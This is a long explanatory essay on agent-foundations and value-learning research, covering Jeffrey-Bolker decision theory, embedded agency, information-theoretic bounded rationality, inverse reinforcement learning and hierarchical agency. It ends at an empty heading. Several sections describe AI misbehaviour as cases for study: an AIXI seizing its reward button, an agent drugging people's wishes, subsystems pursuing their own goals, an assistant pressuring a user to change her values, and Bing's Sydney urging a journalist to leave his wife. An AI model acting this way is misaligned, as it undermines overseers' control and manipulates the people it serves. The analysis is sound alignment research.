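Demski concluded from this picture that probability and utility have no meaning without each other. He found it more natural to see a probability as a measure of how much an agent cares about what happens in a particular world than as an estimate of an objective quantity.

One commenter called the result a cool mathematical trick and asked why anyone should see it as more than that. Another objected that if we start with only a ranking, we have no reason to call the denominator of a ratio "probability". A third preferred the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derived the rules of probability from consistency among beliefs and introduced utility only afterwards. Demski agreed that the correlation between the traveller's choice and her world was weird, but he called it a counterintuitive fact and considered it cheating to rule it out with axioms like Savage's.

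Philosophers had already offered ways to recover unique beliefs. James Joyce adds the agent's judgements of which propositions are more likely to its preferences, and shows that the two together fix the probabilities. Richard Bradley gets the same result by letting the agent have preferences about conditional propositions, such as "if it rains, the match is off". Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory is right not to give unique beliefs, because reasonable demands on preferences alone shouldn't be enough to settle what someone believes.

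I think Joyce's reply is better. Demski's mathematics shows that choices alone don't reveal an agent's beliefs, but it doesn't follow that the agent has no definite beliefs, since there may be other evidence of them. His conclusion is also too strong because an agent's beliefs are ambiguous only about matters it cares about. If a proposition is exactly as desirable as the certain proposition, the factor cV(X) + d is 1 and its probability is the same in every representation. For example, if a coin toss affects nothing, the traveller gives heads a probability of 0.5 both before and after the change.

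Demski later restated the post's point. A utility function assigns a number to each complete description of the world, and people can hardly compare such descriptions. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent can have an expected value for every event without having a utility function, which Demski thinks is closer to how people reason.

### What this means for agents that learn

A Bayesian agent learns by discarding the possibilities that its evidence rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. One reading of Demski's talk is that the result threatens designs for agents that learn this way, though not by making them choose badly. Nesov noted that the same updating rule works for P and for Q, so two representations that agree before a piece of evidence also agree after it. If the traveller learns that she is in Right World, she compares 0.5 with −0.5 on the original numbers and 0.4 with −0.67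 on the new ones, and goes right in both cases.

It is hard to find out what such an agent believes. An engineer could watch it make every possible choice, before and after every possible observation, and still not know whether it thinks a disaster is unlikely or just doesn't mind it much. Value learning has the same problem, because inferring what people want from their choices requires an assumption about what they believe.

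### Agents that are part of their world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) covers the subject of the other talk at length. It starts with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller, sees it only through the screen and can hold all of it in his head. He never has to think about himself, since he isn't in the game. The best-known mathematical model of an ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, is like Alexei. It considers every environment a computer program could produce, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so AIXI can't be one of the environments it considers.

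Emmy, by contrast, is an embedded agent, meaning she is part of the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same stuff, and can change herself. Demski and Garrabrant group the resulting difficulties into four problems: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment.

**Decision theory.** To choose well, an agent has to work out what would happen if it took actions it won't take. This is surprisingly hard for an agent that understands itself. Suppose a program can take either $5 or $10 and is designed to get as much money as possible. It can read its own code, and it searches for proofs about what each choice would pay. If it finds a proof that $5 pays more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. One claim it could try to prove is "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0."

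If the claim had a proof, the program would find it and take the $5. The first half of the claim would then be true. The second half would be true as well, because the program wouldn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. So a proof of the claim would make it true, and the program can prove this about itself. According to a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement. The proof therefore exists, and with enough time to search, the program finds it and takes the $5.

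Jeffrey's theory has a simpler version of the problem. An agent that is certain it won't take the $10 gives that act a probability of zero, so the formula for the act's desirability divides zero by zero. Programmers could make the agent try each action occasionally and at random, but what it learned might mislead it. For example, a security guard who steals once, unpredictably, may get away with it, but an interviewer who is a good judge of character won't hire a guard who steals as a matter of policy.

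**Embedded world-models.** An embedded agent is part of the world it models, so its model can change that world. Suppose it has to map a road that is still under construction, and the builders will look at the map and build the road somewhere else. Every map it can draw will be wrong. Players of rock-paper-scissors who can predict each other face a similar problem, which game theorists solve by having each player choose at random. An embedded agent is also too small to hold a full model of the world. Bayesian updating works best when the truth is among the agent's starting hypotheses, which is never the case for an embedded agent. Nor can it work out everything that follows from what it knows, a problem that belongs to the theory of limited computing power.

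**Robust delegation.** An agent that builds a more capable successor, or becomes one by learning, wants the successor to pursue the original agent's goals. If programmers press a button to reward AIXI when they like what it does, a clever enough AIXI gets more reward by seizing the button than by pleasing them. Daniel Dewey proposed that the agent should judge its plans by its current standard. This removes the incentive to seize the button, because the current standard doesn't favour tampering with the source of reward. But somebody still has to specify the standard. If the standard is to satisfy whatever people want, the agent could give them a drug that makes them want only the drug.

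**Subsystem alignment.** A system designed to build houses might create a part whose only goal is to build stairs. That part would fill the house with stairs. It should build only the stairs the house needs, but if it had to understand everything about houses, there would be no point in delegating to it. Designers may be able to avoid this problem in parts they build deliberately. It is harder to avoid when a system searches through a huge number of possible programs and selects one that happens to pursue a goal of its own. Evolution, for instance, selected for reproduction and produced people, who want many other things. ACS went on to research the wider question of how to describe agents made of agents.

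Demski and Garrabrant present the four problems as signs that researchers have the wrong basic concepts of agency, not as a prediction that AI systems will pick up the smaller banknote. They compare their work to science rather than engineering. This makes their claim hard to test, because a system could do well in practice, as people do, without anyone having solved the problems, and its success wouldn't show that the concepts were sound.

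### Proposed answers

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which dates from 2009 and predates the talks, is one answer to part of the decision problem. An agent using it follows whatever plan would have looked best before it learned anything. Demski and Garrabrant show the advantage with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing, so an agent that updates on what it sees will show it. But Bob can then infer that a hidden card is high, so Alice loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents per game on average. If she commits never to show her card, Bob always says 0.5 and she loses only 25 cents per game. The theory's weakness is that the agent has to foresee every situation at the start, which an agent smaller than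 its world can't do.

More recently, *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* connected the subjects of Demski's two talks. It sets two requirements for a framework that treats the agent as part of nature. The framework should include every proposition the agent can entertain, including propositions about itself, and leave out whatever the agent considers impossible. Savage's framework meets neither requirement, because it keeps acts apart from the states the agent has beliefs about and makes the agent rank acts that couldn't exist. Jeffrey and Bolker's meets both. If this is right, ambiguous beliefs are one drawback of a theory in which an agent can think about itself.

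Leaving out impossible events also leaves out actions the agent is certain it won't take, so the problem of the $5 and the $10 returns. One reply in the post's discussion is that much talk of what might have been is really about the future. Someone who picks the room with no money in it and says "I should have chosen the other one" has learned something useful for the next pair of rooms. This helps with choices that recur, but not with a choice an agent faces only once. The post doesn't claim to solve every problem of embedded agency, and one co-author thinks the framework needs more machinery to represent how an agent comes to see itself as having control over anything.

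*The entangled dimensions of decision theory* separates three meanings of the question "what would happen if I chose this action?" It can mean what the agent should expect on learning that it chooses the action, what would change if something outside the agent set the action, or what else would be different if the agent's decision procedure produced that output. Suppose two copies of a program must each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate. If one learns that it will cooperate, it should expect the other to cooperate too. If an outsider forced one to cooperate, the other would be unaffected. If their shared procedure produced "cooperate", both would cooperate. People who agree on all the physical facts can still disagree about which of the three should guide the choice. The third seems the most natural for an agent that knows it has copies, but it requires the agent to reason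 about what would follow if a fixed program gave an output that it doesn't give, which is the kind of reasoning the program that took the $5 got wrong.

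## How can a theory describe agents with limited computing power?

An agent that maximises expected utility compares all its options and picks the best, however many there are and however long the comparison takes. Nobody can do this in a game of chess, let alone when choosing a career. At the first school, Daniel Braun presented a theory of bounded rationality in which an agent weighs the benefit of a better choice against the computation needed to find it. The agent starts with a habit or a first guess and improves on it only as far as this trade-off justifies. Researchers in value learning, Filan's subject, need a theory of this kind because inferring people's values from their choices requires allowing for the limits on their thinking.

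A theory can model a limited agent by looking for the best program that a particular machine can run, or by giving up on optimisation and studying rules of thumb. Perhaps the most obvious approach is to let the agent weigh the benefit of more thought against the time and computation it requires. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, reject this as a general solution because deciding how long to think is itself a decision, often a harder one than the original. If the agent also accounted for the thought that this decision takes, it would face yet another decision, and so on without end.

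In this theory, the agent instead works on its original problem until something interrupts it at a moment it can't foresee. According to *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014), the agent will then appear to an outside observer to be trading utility against the cost of information, although it never calculates that cost. The theory therefore describes the agent's choices rather than the reasoning that produces them.

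### The price of a decision

Braun began with a model of search in which an agent draws options at random until it finds one in a target set. If a tenth of the options are in the target, it needs ten draws on average. Ortega and colleagues require the cost of a search to depend only on the target's probability, to vary smoothly with it and to be higher for rarer targets. They also require costs to add up when the agent narrows its options in stages. Finding one option in a hundred must therefore cost twice as much as finding one in ten, because the agent could first narrow the options to a tenth and then to a tenth of those. Only a logarithm meets these requirements, so a target with probability q costs −(1/β) log q. The number β sets the exchange rate between information and utility, and when β is high, a search takes away little utility.

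*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives a physical reason for the same cost. Every agent is a physical system that has to change its state to process information, and changing that state takes work. For example, the work a piston does to push a single gas molecule into a fraction q of its box is proportional to −log q. Turning a coin or a train around takes more work than moving a molecule, so each device has its own conversion factor between information and work.

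The requirement that the effort of separate steps add up is open to question. It implies that finding one option in a thousand takes three times as much effort as finding one in ten, although a blind search takes a hundred times as many draws. This fits looking up a word in a dictionary, where each step rules out most of the remaining pages, better than it fits blind search. Ortega and colleagues' own example of a large problem, finding the longest straw in a disordered pile, is a blind search.

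### The free-energy formula

Let p0(x) be the probability that the agent picks option x by default, before it has thought about the decision, and let p(x) be the probability afterwards. Making an option r times as likely as it was costs (1/β) log r. Averaged over the options the agent might pick, this comes to (1/β) KL(p‖p0), where

KL(p‖p0) = sum over all x of p(x) log(p(x)/p0(x)).

This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. It is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The agent chooses p to maximise

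E_p[U] − (1/β) KL(p‖p0),

which is its expected utility minus the price of the information. Physicists use an expression of the same form, the free energy, for systems at a fixed temperature.

To find the best p, suppose the agent moves a little probability from option y to option x. For each unit it moves, its expected utility rises by U(x) − U(y), and its cost rises by (1/β)[log(p(x)/p0(x)) − log(p(y)/p0(y))]. At the maximum these must be equal for every pair of options, or the agent could gain by moving more. So log(p(x)/p0(x)) − βU(x) is the same for every option, and therefore

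p(x) = p0(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z.

Z is the sum of p0(x) exp(βU(x)) over all options, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The expression is concave in p, so it has no other maxima.

Suppose a commuter takes the bus 90% of the time and cycles 10% of the time when she doesn't think about it. Cycling is worth 1 to her and the bus 0. Her default odds of cycling are 1 to 9, and the formula multiplies them by exp(β). With β = 2, they become about 7.4 to 9, so she cycles 45% of the time. The information needed to shift her choices from the default is 0.45 × log(0.45/0.1) + 0.55 × log(0.55/0.9), or about 0.41 nats. Dividing by β converts this to a penalty of 0.20 in units of utility.

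| β | Probability of cycling | KL divergence (nats) | Price in utility | Expected utility minus price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 1.96 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Towards infinity | 1 | 2.30 | 0 | 1 |

As β approaches 0, information becomes too hard to get, and the commuter follows her habit. As β grows without limit, information takes no effort to get and she always picks the better option, so expected utility theory is a special case. For values in between, she chooses at random, with a bias towards the better option.

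Ortega and Braun also allow β to be negative, which can describe distrust. Suppose one box holds 50 black and 50 white balls, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the known box, whether the winning colour is black or white. No single belief about the unknown box explains both choices. Now suppose a person's belief p0 gives the unknown box an even chance of holding 25 or 75 winning balls. With β = −2, the formula shifts her belief towards the worse case, and a bet that pays 1 is worth 0.44 to her instead of 0.5. This happens whichever colour wins, so she always prefers the known box.

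Developers use the free-energy expression when they train language models on human feedback. The default is the model before this training, and the utility is a score for how much people would like an answer. The KL penalty stops the model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour as training raises the score.

### Choosing without comparing everything

An agent can follow the formula without computing Z by using rejection sampling. Z is a sum over all the options, which seems to make the formula harder to use than simply picking the best one. In rejection sampling, the agent draws an option x from its default and accepts it with probability exp(β(U(x) − U*)), where U* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws again. Ortega and colleagues prove that this produces exactly the probabilities in the formula.

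The commuter always accepts the bicycle when it comes to mind. With β = 2, she accepts the bus 13.5% of the times it comes to mind, and she considers 4.5 options on average before accepting one. That average rises to 9.4 when β = 5 and to 10 when she accepts only the bicycle. These counts include repeats, so with only two options she would do better to compare them directly.

The method is useful when there are many options. Ortega and colleagues simulated an agent choosing among a million policies. The number it inspected depended on β and on how common good policies were, but not on the total number. The effort grew roughly in proportion to β, while each increase in effort added less utility than the one before. The agent must know U* or an upper limit on it, and if that limit is too high, the agent rejects more options than necessary.

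### Inferring values from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a method of value learning that looks for a reward to explain observed behaviour. An AI system could use it to learn what people want, so its designers would not have to write a complete list of those wants. The system would learn people's preferences over long-term outcomes in the ambitious version, and their immediate subgoals in a narrower one.

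Early work on inverse reinforcement learning implicitly assumed that people act perfectly. Researchers now usually assume that people are noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose an action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value). Cundy and Filan (2018) point out in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Ortega and Braun's work gives this assumption some justification. This rule is the free-energy formula for an agent whose default is to choose every action with equal probability.

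People rarely have such an even default. The commuter with β = 2, for example, prefers the bicycle but rides the bus 55% of the time out of habit. An observer who assumes an even default will mistake this habit for a slight preference for the bus, and watching her for another year would only make the observer more confident in that conclusion.

An even default also depends on how the observer counts the options. If the choice is between a bus and one other option, the bus gets half of the default probability, but listing red and blue buses separately raises the total for buses to two thirds. Ortega and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the red and blue buses share the original half, but somebody then has to decide which options belong together.

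The standard method of learning from human feedback has the same weakness. It assumes that a rater comparing two answers is more likely to choose the one she values more, and it doesn't account for habit. If raters tend to pick the longer answer without reading either closely, the system learns that people value length.

Filan's lecture also covered cooperative IRL, in which a person and an AI system both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person then has a reason to teach, for example by demonstrating a task slowly. Teaching gives the system more informative behaviour to learn from, but to interpret that behaviour, the system still needs a model of how people choose.

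### People who plan in large steps

Some departures from perfect rationality are systematic, so random noise describes them badly. Cundy and Filan studied hierarchical planning, in which a person chooses among familiar routines instead of individual movements. Someone crossing a city might choose between walking and taking a taxi without thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which would be faster. If she takes the taxi, a researcher using standard IRL could wrongly infer that she enjoys taxi rides.

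They first tested this on a simulated taxi driver in a grid of 25 squares. The driver had to deliver passengers, and up to five squares were pleasant or quick to drive through. The driver's reward function depended on which squares these were, and there were about 6.7 million possible reward functions. The driver also had useful but imperfect routines, like that of someone who gets to a landmark by first driving to her workplace next to it.

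With data from more trips, the standard method gave the true reward function a lower and lower probability. A method that allowed for the routines continued to give it a high probability. In a harder version, the observer had only a list of possible routines. After five trips, the method that allowed for routines gave the true reward function a probability of 0.55, and the standard method gave it less than 0.03. Cundy and Filan had programmed the driver to plan in this way, so the experiment shows how much ignoring hierarchical planning can distort the inferred reward function, but not how common such planning is.

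Their evidence about people comes from Wikispeedia, an online game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. Cundy and Filan tried to use a player's first few clicks to tell the player's real target from another article at the same distance. Guessing would be right half the time. Standard IRL was right 62% of the time on average, and the hierarchical method 66%. The model fitted best when players were assumed to navigate expertly to about 150 familiar pages, starting with popular ones such as "United States" and "Europe".

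That is modest evidence that people plan hierarchically. The gain was four percentage points, and the method did only about as well as an existing one that compares the topics of articles. A predictor with hand-picked features beat both. The method is also hard to scale, because the number of ways to divide a long series of actions into routines can grow exponentially.

Irrational behaviour can reveal more about people's values than rational behaviour does. *Human irrationality* (2021) includes a simulated world with a large and a small source of reward. A perfectly rational person always heads for the large one, so an observer can't tell whether she values the small one at all. A short-sighted person goes for the small one whenever it has some value to her, so her choice shows whether it does. All but one of the kinds of irrationality in the study could improve inference at some setting.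 But the observer has to know how the person is irrational. An observer who assumed the short-sighted person was rational would conclude that she prefers the small reward.

### Can behaviour separate values from mistakes?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that observers can't work out how someone is irrational from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward function, which represents her values, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

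For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour. More data wouldn't help identify the person's reward function, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Consider a woman who buys cigarettes every day. Several explanations fit, and the free-energy formula can represent all of them.

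| Her values | How she chooses | In the formula |
|---|---|---|
| She likes smoking | She picks what she likes most | β towards infinity |
| She would rather not smoke | She gives in to a strong habit | β positive but small, p0 heavily favouring cigarettes |
| She cares about nothing | She follows a fixed routine | p0 equal to her behaviour, U zero everywhere |
| She hates smoking | She always picks what she likes least | β towards minus infinity |

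The bottom two explanations are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that scientists' usual preference for simple explanations doesn't rule them out. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to produce the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The fixed routine consists of the behaviour and an empty set of values, so it is close to that minimum. Adding two minus signs to the true explanation, one to the values and one to the planner, reverses it. In the free-energy formula, changing the signs of both β and U leaves every probability the same. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the true one, and a system that acted on it would work against everything the woman wants.

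They also argue, though this part is a conjecture, that the true explanation is probably much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every bias. For instance, people will pay different amounts for the same goods after thinking of an irrelevant number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. What counts as a mistake also varies between cultures, and even for the same person on different occasions.

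Critics reply that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists explain events by combining initial conditions with laws, but they could instead propose an empty universe and a single law listing everything that will ever happen. This would be nearly as short as the shortest explanation of those events. The critics add that the true explanation of a person's behaviour can be very complex and still be the shortest one. If values and a planner produce what people do, describing them may be the most compact way to describe the behaviour.

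The reply is a strong objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't rule out the reversed explanation. An AI system that serves people needs to know their values, and two explanations that predict the same behaviour can lead it to take opposite actions. This matters less in physics, where researchers mostly want predictions and lose little if two theories predict the same events. The simplest account of a brain also may not divide into values and a planner. People would then have to decide which parts of it a system should respect and which it should correct.

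Armstrong and Mindermann still see some hope for value learning, because people judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree. To agree, people must share assumptions beyond simplicity, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. One is that β is positive, which rules out the possibility that the woman always does what she likes least. Choosing her default is much harder, because it determines whether smoking counts as her preference or her habit.

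### Where the default and the price come from

The modeller has to supply both p0 and β in the free-energy formula, and can fit almost any single pattern of choices if free to adjust them. The formula also doesn't specify what computation the agent performs. Rejection sampling produces the right probabilities, but so might many other procedures, and the information cost isn't a count of their steps. The commuter's 0.41 nats would correspond to a search that averages 1.5 draws, but rejection sampling takes her 4.5. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) partly fills this gap by building decisions out of small steps, each of which reduces the agent's uncertainty about what to do.

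A modeller can specify a limit on information instead of β. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) fixes how many nats an agent can process, then finds the β at which the agent reaches that limit. If the commuter can process 0.41 nats, β must be 2. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) applies the same method to economic choice and recovers standard consumer demand. It treats the link with physics as a shared mathematical form, not a claim about real heat or energy. A limit on information is easier to interpret than β, but somebody still has to measure it.

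Economists can also derive the default. In their theory of rational inattention, the subject of *On Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets* (2026), the default is the agent's average behaviour across all the situations it meets. Suppose it rains on one day in ten, and a walker gains 1 for making the right choice about her umbrella. With β = 2, she does best to leave it at home every day and never check the forecast. With β = 3, checking becomes worthwhile, and she takes the umbrella on about 55% of rainy days and almost never on dry ones. Her default follows from how often it rains and how hard it is for her to get information. The theory assumes that she has already adapted to her surroundings, so it may describe someone new to the area badly.

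In *Body-Reservoir Governance in Repeated Games* (2026), agents play a game repeatedly, and their default is instead the pattern that a physical system in their bodies settles into. The penalty for departing from this default still comes from outside the model, because it depends on what the agent is made of.

Other recent work applies the information cost to belief updates. Bayes' rule is the free-energy formula with β = 1 and the utility of a hypothesis set to the logarithm of how probable it makes the evidence. Suppose someone is 80% confident in a claim and then sees evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is false. By Bayes' rule, her confidence should fall to 50%. If the information cost is given twice the weight, so that β = 0.5, her confidence falls only to 67%.

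*On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (Hyland and Albarracin, 2025) adds the benefits of holding a belief, such as comfort or acceptance by a group. In its simulations, agents favoured evidence for what they already believed, and the beliefs of different groups diverged. The model reproduces these patterns only qualitatively and has adjustable weights, so the simulations are weak evidence that the costs and benefits it models cause the same biases in people. If they do, an AI system that learns from what people say they believe will also learn beliefs that people hold because of these benefits.

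ACS has also studied what happens when several bounded agents interact. *Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, including Kulveit, 2024) describes agents that minimise the gap between what they expect to happen and what they would like to happen. This gap is a kind of free energy closer to the one in active inference, a theory from neuroscience, than to Braun's, which has a similar form but a different interpretation. In a free-energy equilibrium, every agent minimises its own free energy, given what the others do. The agents can differ in how rational they are, and their models of the world can be wrong, so the framework describes people dealing with AI systems more realistically than standard game theory does.

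To study cooperation, they compare such an equilibrium with what the agents would do if they minimised their free energy jointly. The two can differ greatly. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) warns that a society may settle into an equilibrium in which a few agents harm the rest by controlling them, and it leaves open how to steer towards a better one.

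## What is hierarchical agency, and does a theory of it exist?

In hierarchical agency, the parts of an agent are agents too. A company consists of departments and a department consists of people, and it can make sense to attribute goals to all three. Jan Kulveit of ACS argues that researchers lack a good mathematical theory of how such a whole relates to its parts. The free-energy equilibria that he and his colleagues published in 2024 don't provide one, because they mainly describe agents on the same level. Other researchers have proposed partial theories. The most developed one treats agents as probability distributions and gives conditions under which several agents gain by combining into one, but it doesn't explain how the combined agent acts on its members.

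### When a group counts as an agent

Kulveit takes his test for agency from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. An observer can apply the laws of physics, ask what the system is designed to do, or attribute beliefs and desires to it. Dennett called the last of these the intentional stance. "The cat is chasing the mouse" lets an observer predict a lot from six words, whereas a physical description of the cat would be enormous. In a 2024 interview with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit calls a system an agent when a description in terms of beliefs and desires is short and efficient.

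The same test works for groups. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), a dialogue between Kulveit and the AI model Claude, a group counts as a superagent if treating it as an agent helps to predict it. An ant colony qualifies because it is easier to predict by supposing that it is trying to grow and protect its queen than by tracking every ant. A crowd in a shopping centre does not, because its members have separate errands. Kulveit is interested in systems where treating things as agents helps on at least two levels at once, such as a company and its employees.

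He admits he has no satisfactory answer to what makes a superagent real. The test gives degrees rather than a sharp line, and the result may depend on who is predicting. An investor may do well to think of a company as one agent, while a manager inside it has to think about rival departments.

Game theory describes how agents on the same level cooperate, threaten and betray one another. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* calls this "horizontal" and calls for a "vertical" game theory to complement it. Kulveit's main example of what current theory misses is a cult. Its members approve of what they are doing, and their utility functions match the cult's, so a standard model would show no conflict. But they have lost some of their agency, and behave a little like robots carrying out a strategy that benefits the group. Agency can also shift so far toward the parts that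 the superagent, the larger agent they make up, falls apart. In a family that works well, both the family and its members gain.

A commenter on the founding post pointed out that economists already make extensive use of game theory to study relations between a firm and its employees, managers and contractors. That weakens the claim that vertical relations have no mathematics. But economists usually represent the firm by an owner or manager, who is another player on the same level as the rest. Such a model can explain a bonus scheme, but it doesn't treat the firm as an agent composed of its employees.

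### What Kulveit asks of a theory

He first requires the whole and its parts to be the same type of mathematical object. The whole can then be part of something larger, and the theory is scale-free: it works the same way at every level. The objects must also have something like beliefs and goals, which may differ between levels. Finally, the theory must be rich enough to describe real situations, including those in which one level has goals about another. For example, a company may want its employees to be more loyal, and a team may compete with the company for that loyalty.

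Kulveit compares the study of hierarchical agency today to the study of conflict before game theory. Generals, gamblers and moralists all knew something about threats and cooperation, but few people would have expected one mathematical theory to cover both. He sees similar gaps today wherever people deal with agents made of agents, and hopes for an equally simple theory. Ideally, it would define what it means for a superagent to be kind to the subagents that make it up. The comparison is a reason to look for a theory but weak evidence that one exists. Companies, bodies and minds may hold together for unrelated reasons, in which case a single theory would either leave out most of what matters or be too general to predict anything.

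### Which part of a person should an AI system serve?

The founding post applies the idea to the principal, the person an AI system is supposed to serve. Many alignment proposals assume that the principal has consistent preferences. ACS instead considers a person H with parts p₁, p₂ and so on, which share a picture of the world but want different things. A rule, such as voting, combines their wishes. Developers then need a function f that takes H and returns an aligned AI system. This is difficult because "aligned with H" has several meanings.

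Suppose H is a woman deciding about her career, with three parts that score her options as follows.

| Option | Ambition | Family feeling | Wish for rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job abroad | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Present job | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| Part-time work | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

An assistant that lets the parts vote will recommend part-time work, which wins by two to one. An assistant that adds up the scores will recommend her present job. An obedient assistant will apply for the job abroad if she gives her instructions after a good meeting, when her ambition is strongest. All three assistants are aligned with her in some sense, but they disagree about what to do. Choosing a rule is also a substantive decision, because voting ignores how much each part cares, while adding assumes that the parts' scores are on a common scale.

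An assistant could also change her, for example by persuading her that ambition is foolish. If her ambitious part then scored the options as the other two parts do, part-time work would total 18, more than any option did before. An assistant that maximises the total therefore has a reason to remove her inner conflicts, even if nobody asked it to. ACS warned in the founding post that an apparently successful alignment method could create this incentive, and that putting people under such pressure seems dangerous.

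Developers need an account of which changes to people's wishes are acceptable. Banning all changes would go too far, since people outgrow some wishes and are often glad of it. Yudkowsky once proposed coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that an AI system should do roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Kulveit doesn't consider this a solution, and he and Filan agreed that it has no equations.

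Kulveit's real-world example is Sydney, the persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in some long conversations. It told a *New York Times* journalist that his marriage was empty and that he should leave his wife. Most people saw a plain failure of alignment. Kulveit doesn't dispute that, but notes that the journalist also wanted a good story and got one, and that Microsoft had told the model to be engaging. An observer can easily match bad behaviour to somebody's wish, so the match doesn't show that Sydney was acting on the journalist's wish. Kulveit offers that explanation only as a possibility.

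He also doubts that developers can leave the problem to AI assistants about as capable as people, because a balance among conflicting wishes may depend on how well each part can reason. He wants experiments on simpler cases, such as whether a position in a board game still favours the same player when both players become stronger. If it doesn't, making a person or an AI system more intelligent could also change which of their wishes prevail.

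Filan isn't sure that human minds consist of interacting subagents, but the career example requires only conflicting wishes and more than one way to weigh them. The same difficulty arises if H is a company whose managers, customers and employees disagree.

AI systems may have inner conflicts as well. Kulveit suggests that one part of a language model might track helpfulness and another harmlessness. A commenter on the founding post made a similar argument about a three-layer network trained by reinforcement learning. An observer can call the network one agent or three agents that pass messages, and the training is the same either way. If training adjusted each layer only for its own task, such as helping people or solving mathematical problems, the layers would come to value different things. The commenter acknowledged that real networks specialise much less neatly.

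### Why ACS looks to active inference

Active inference starts from predictive processing, an account of perception in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and only the errors in those predictions travel up from the senses. This reverses much of the classical picture, in which the brain receives a stream of sensory data and turns it into more and more abstract representations. Kulveit considers predictive processing fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists.

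The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others extended the idea to action, which is more controversial. Suppose a woman expects to be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds, but her hand is empty. Her brain can remove the error by giving up the expectation or by moving her hand to the cup. Active inference describes both with the same equations.

A system that only reduced its prediction errors would look for predictable surroundings, and might never eat. The theory therefore includes fixed priors, which are expectations that experience can't revise. If a person's body temperature falls, her brain doesn't learn to expect a lower one, so she has to warm up. She can learn other expectations, such as expecting to wear a sweater outdoors after some cold days, and this expectation works like a goal when she is about to leave the house.

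Filan objected that a belief should change to fit the world, while a desire makes a person change the world. A photograph of a cup shouldn't satisfy someone who expects to see a cup. Kulveit replied that the brain can treat the future cup as given and infer the most likely muscle positions along the way. That explains how prediction could produce movement, but the theory still has to specify which expectations the brain should keep. Fixed priors do this for simple needs such as warmth, but less clearly for goals such as a career.

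The theory is attractive for hierarchical agency for two reasons. It expresses everything as roughly one type of object, beliefs, and a theory of hierarchical agency needs the same type at every level. In the versions closest to neuroscience, levels also influence each other in both directions, with predictions going down and errors going up. Kulveit thinks that Friston's broadest claims, which cover all living things, may go too far, and he compares the field to physics in the 1920s, when nobody was sure which formulations were equivalent. He told Filan that ACS was taking inspiration from this mathematics, but said, "I would not claim we are there yet".

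### Votes, markets and frames

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a decision. It covers how members influence the group, but usually not how the group influences its members, and the result is often a decision or a contract rather than another agent. Even when the result is a ranking, it may not look like an agent's preferences. Suppose one voter prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and a third C to A to B. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the group's preferences are circular even though each voter's are consistent.

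Markets do better on this point, because traders' bids set the price and the price changes what the traders do. Some theories of bounded rationality put a market inside a single agent. In one that Filan mentions, many tiny agents bid for control of the next action, and the winner receives whatever reward the action earns. Kulveit likes the two-way influence but thinks bids convey too little. Members of a real group also talk, advise one another and make deals on the side, and even a few such deals change how a market behaves. Weak traders may also go out of business, whereas a person usually hopes her minor wishes will survive. The theory Filan describes avoids this by giving every bidder a regular income.

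A third candidate is Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which offer a flexible way to divide a situation into an agent and its environment. The agents in a frame have choices but no goals, so Cartesian frames cannot express the sentence "the cult wants its members to be more cultish."

### A model of collective intent

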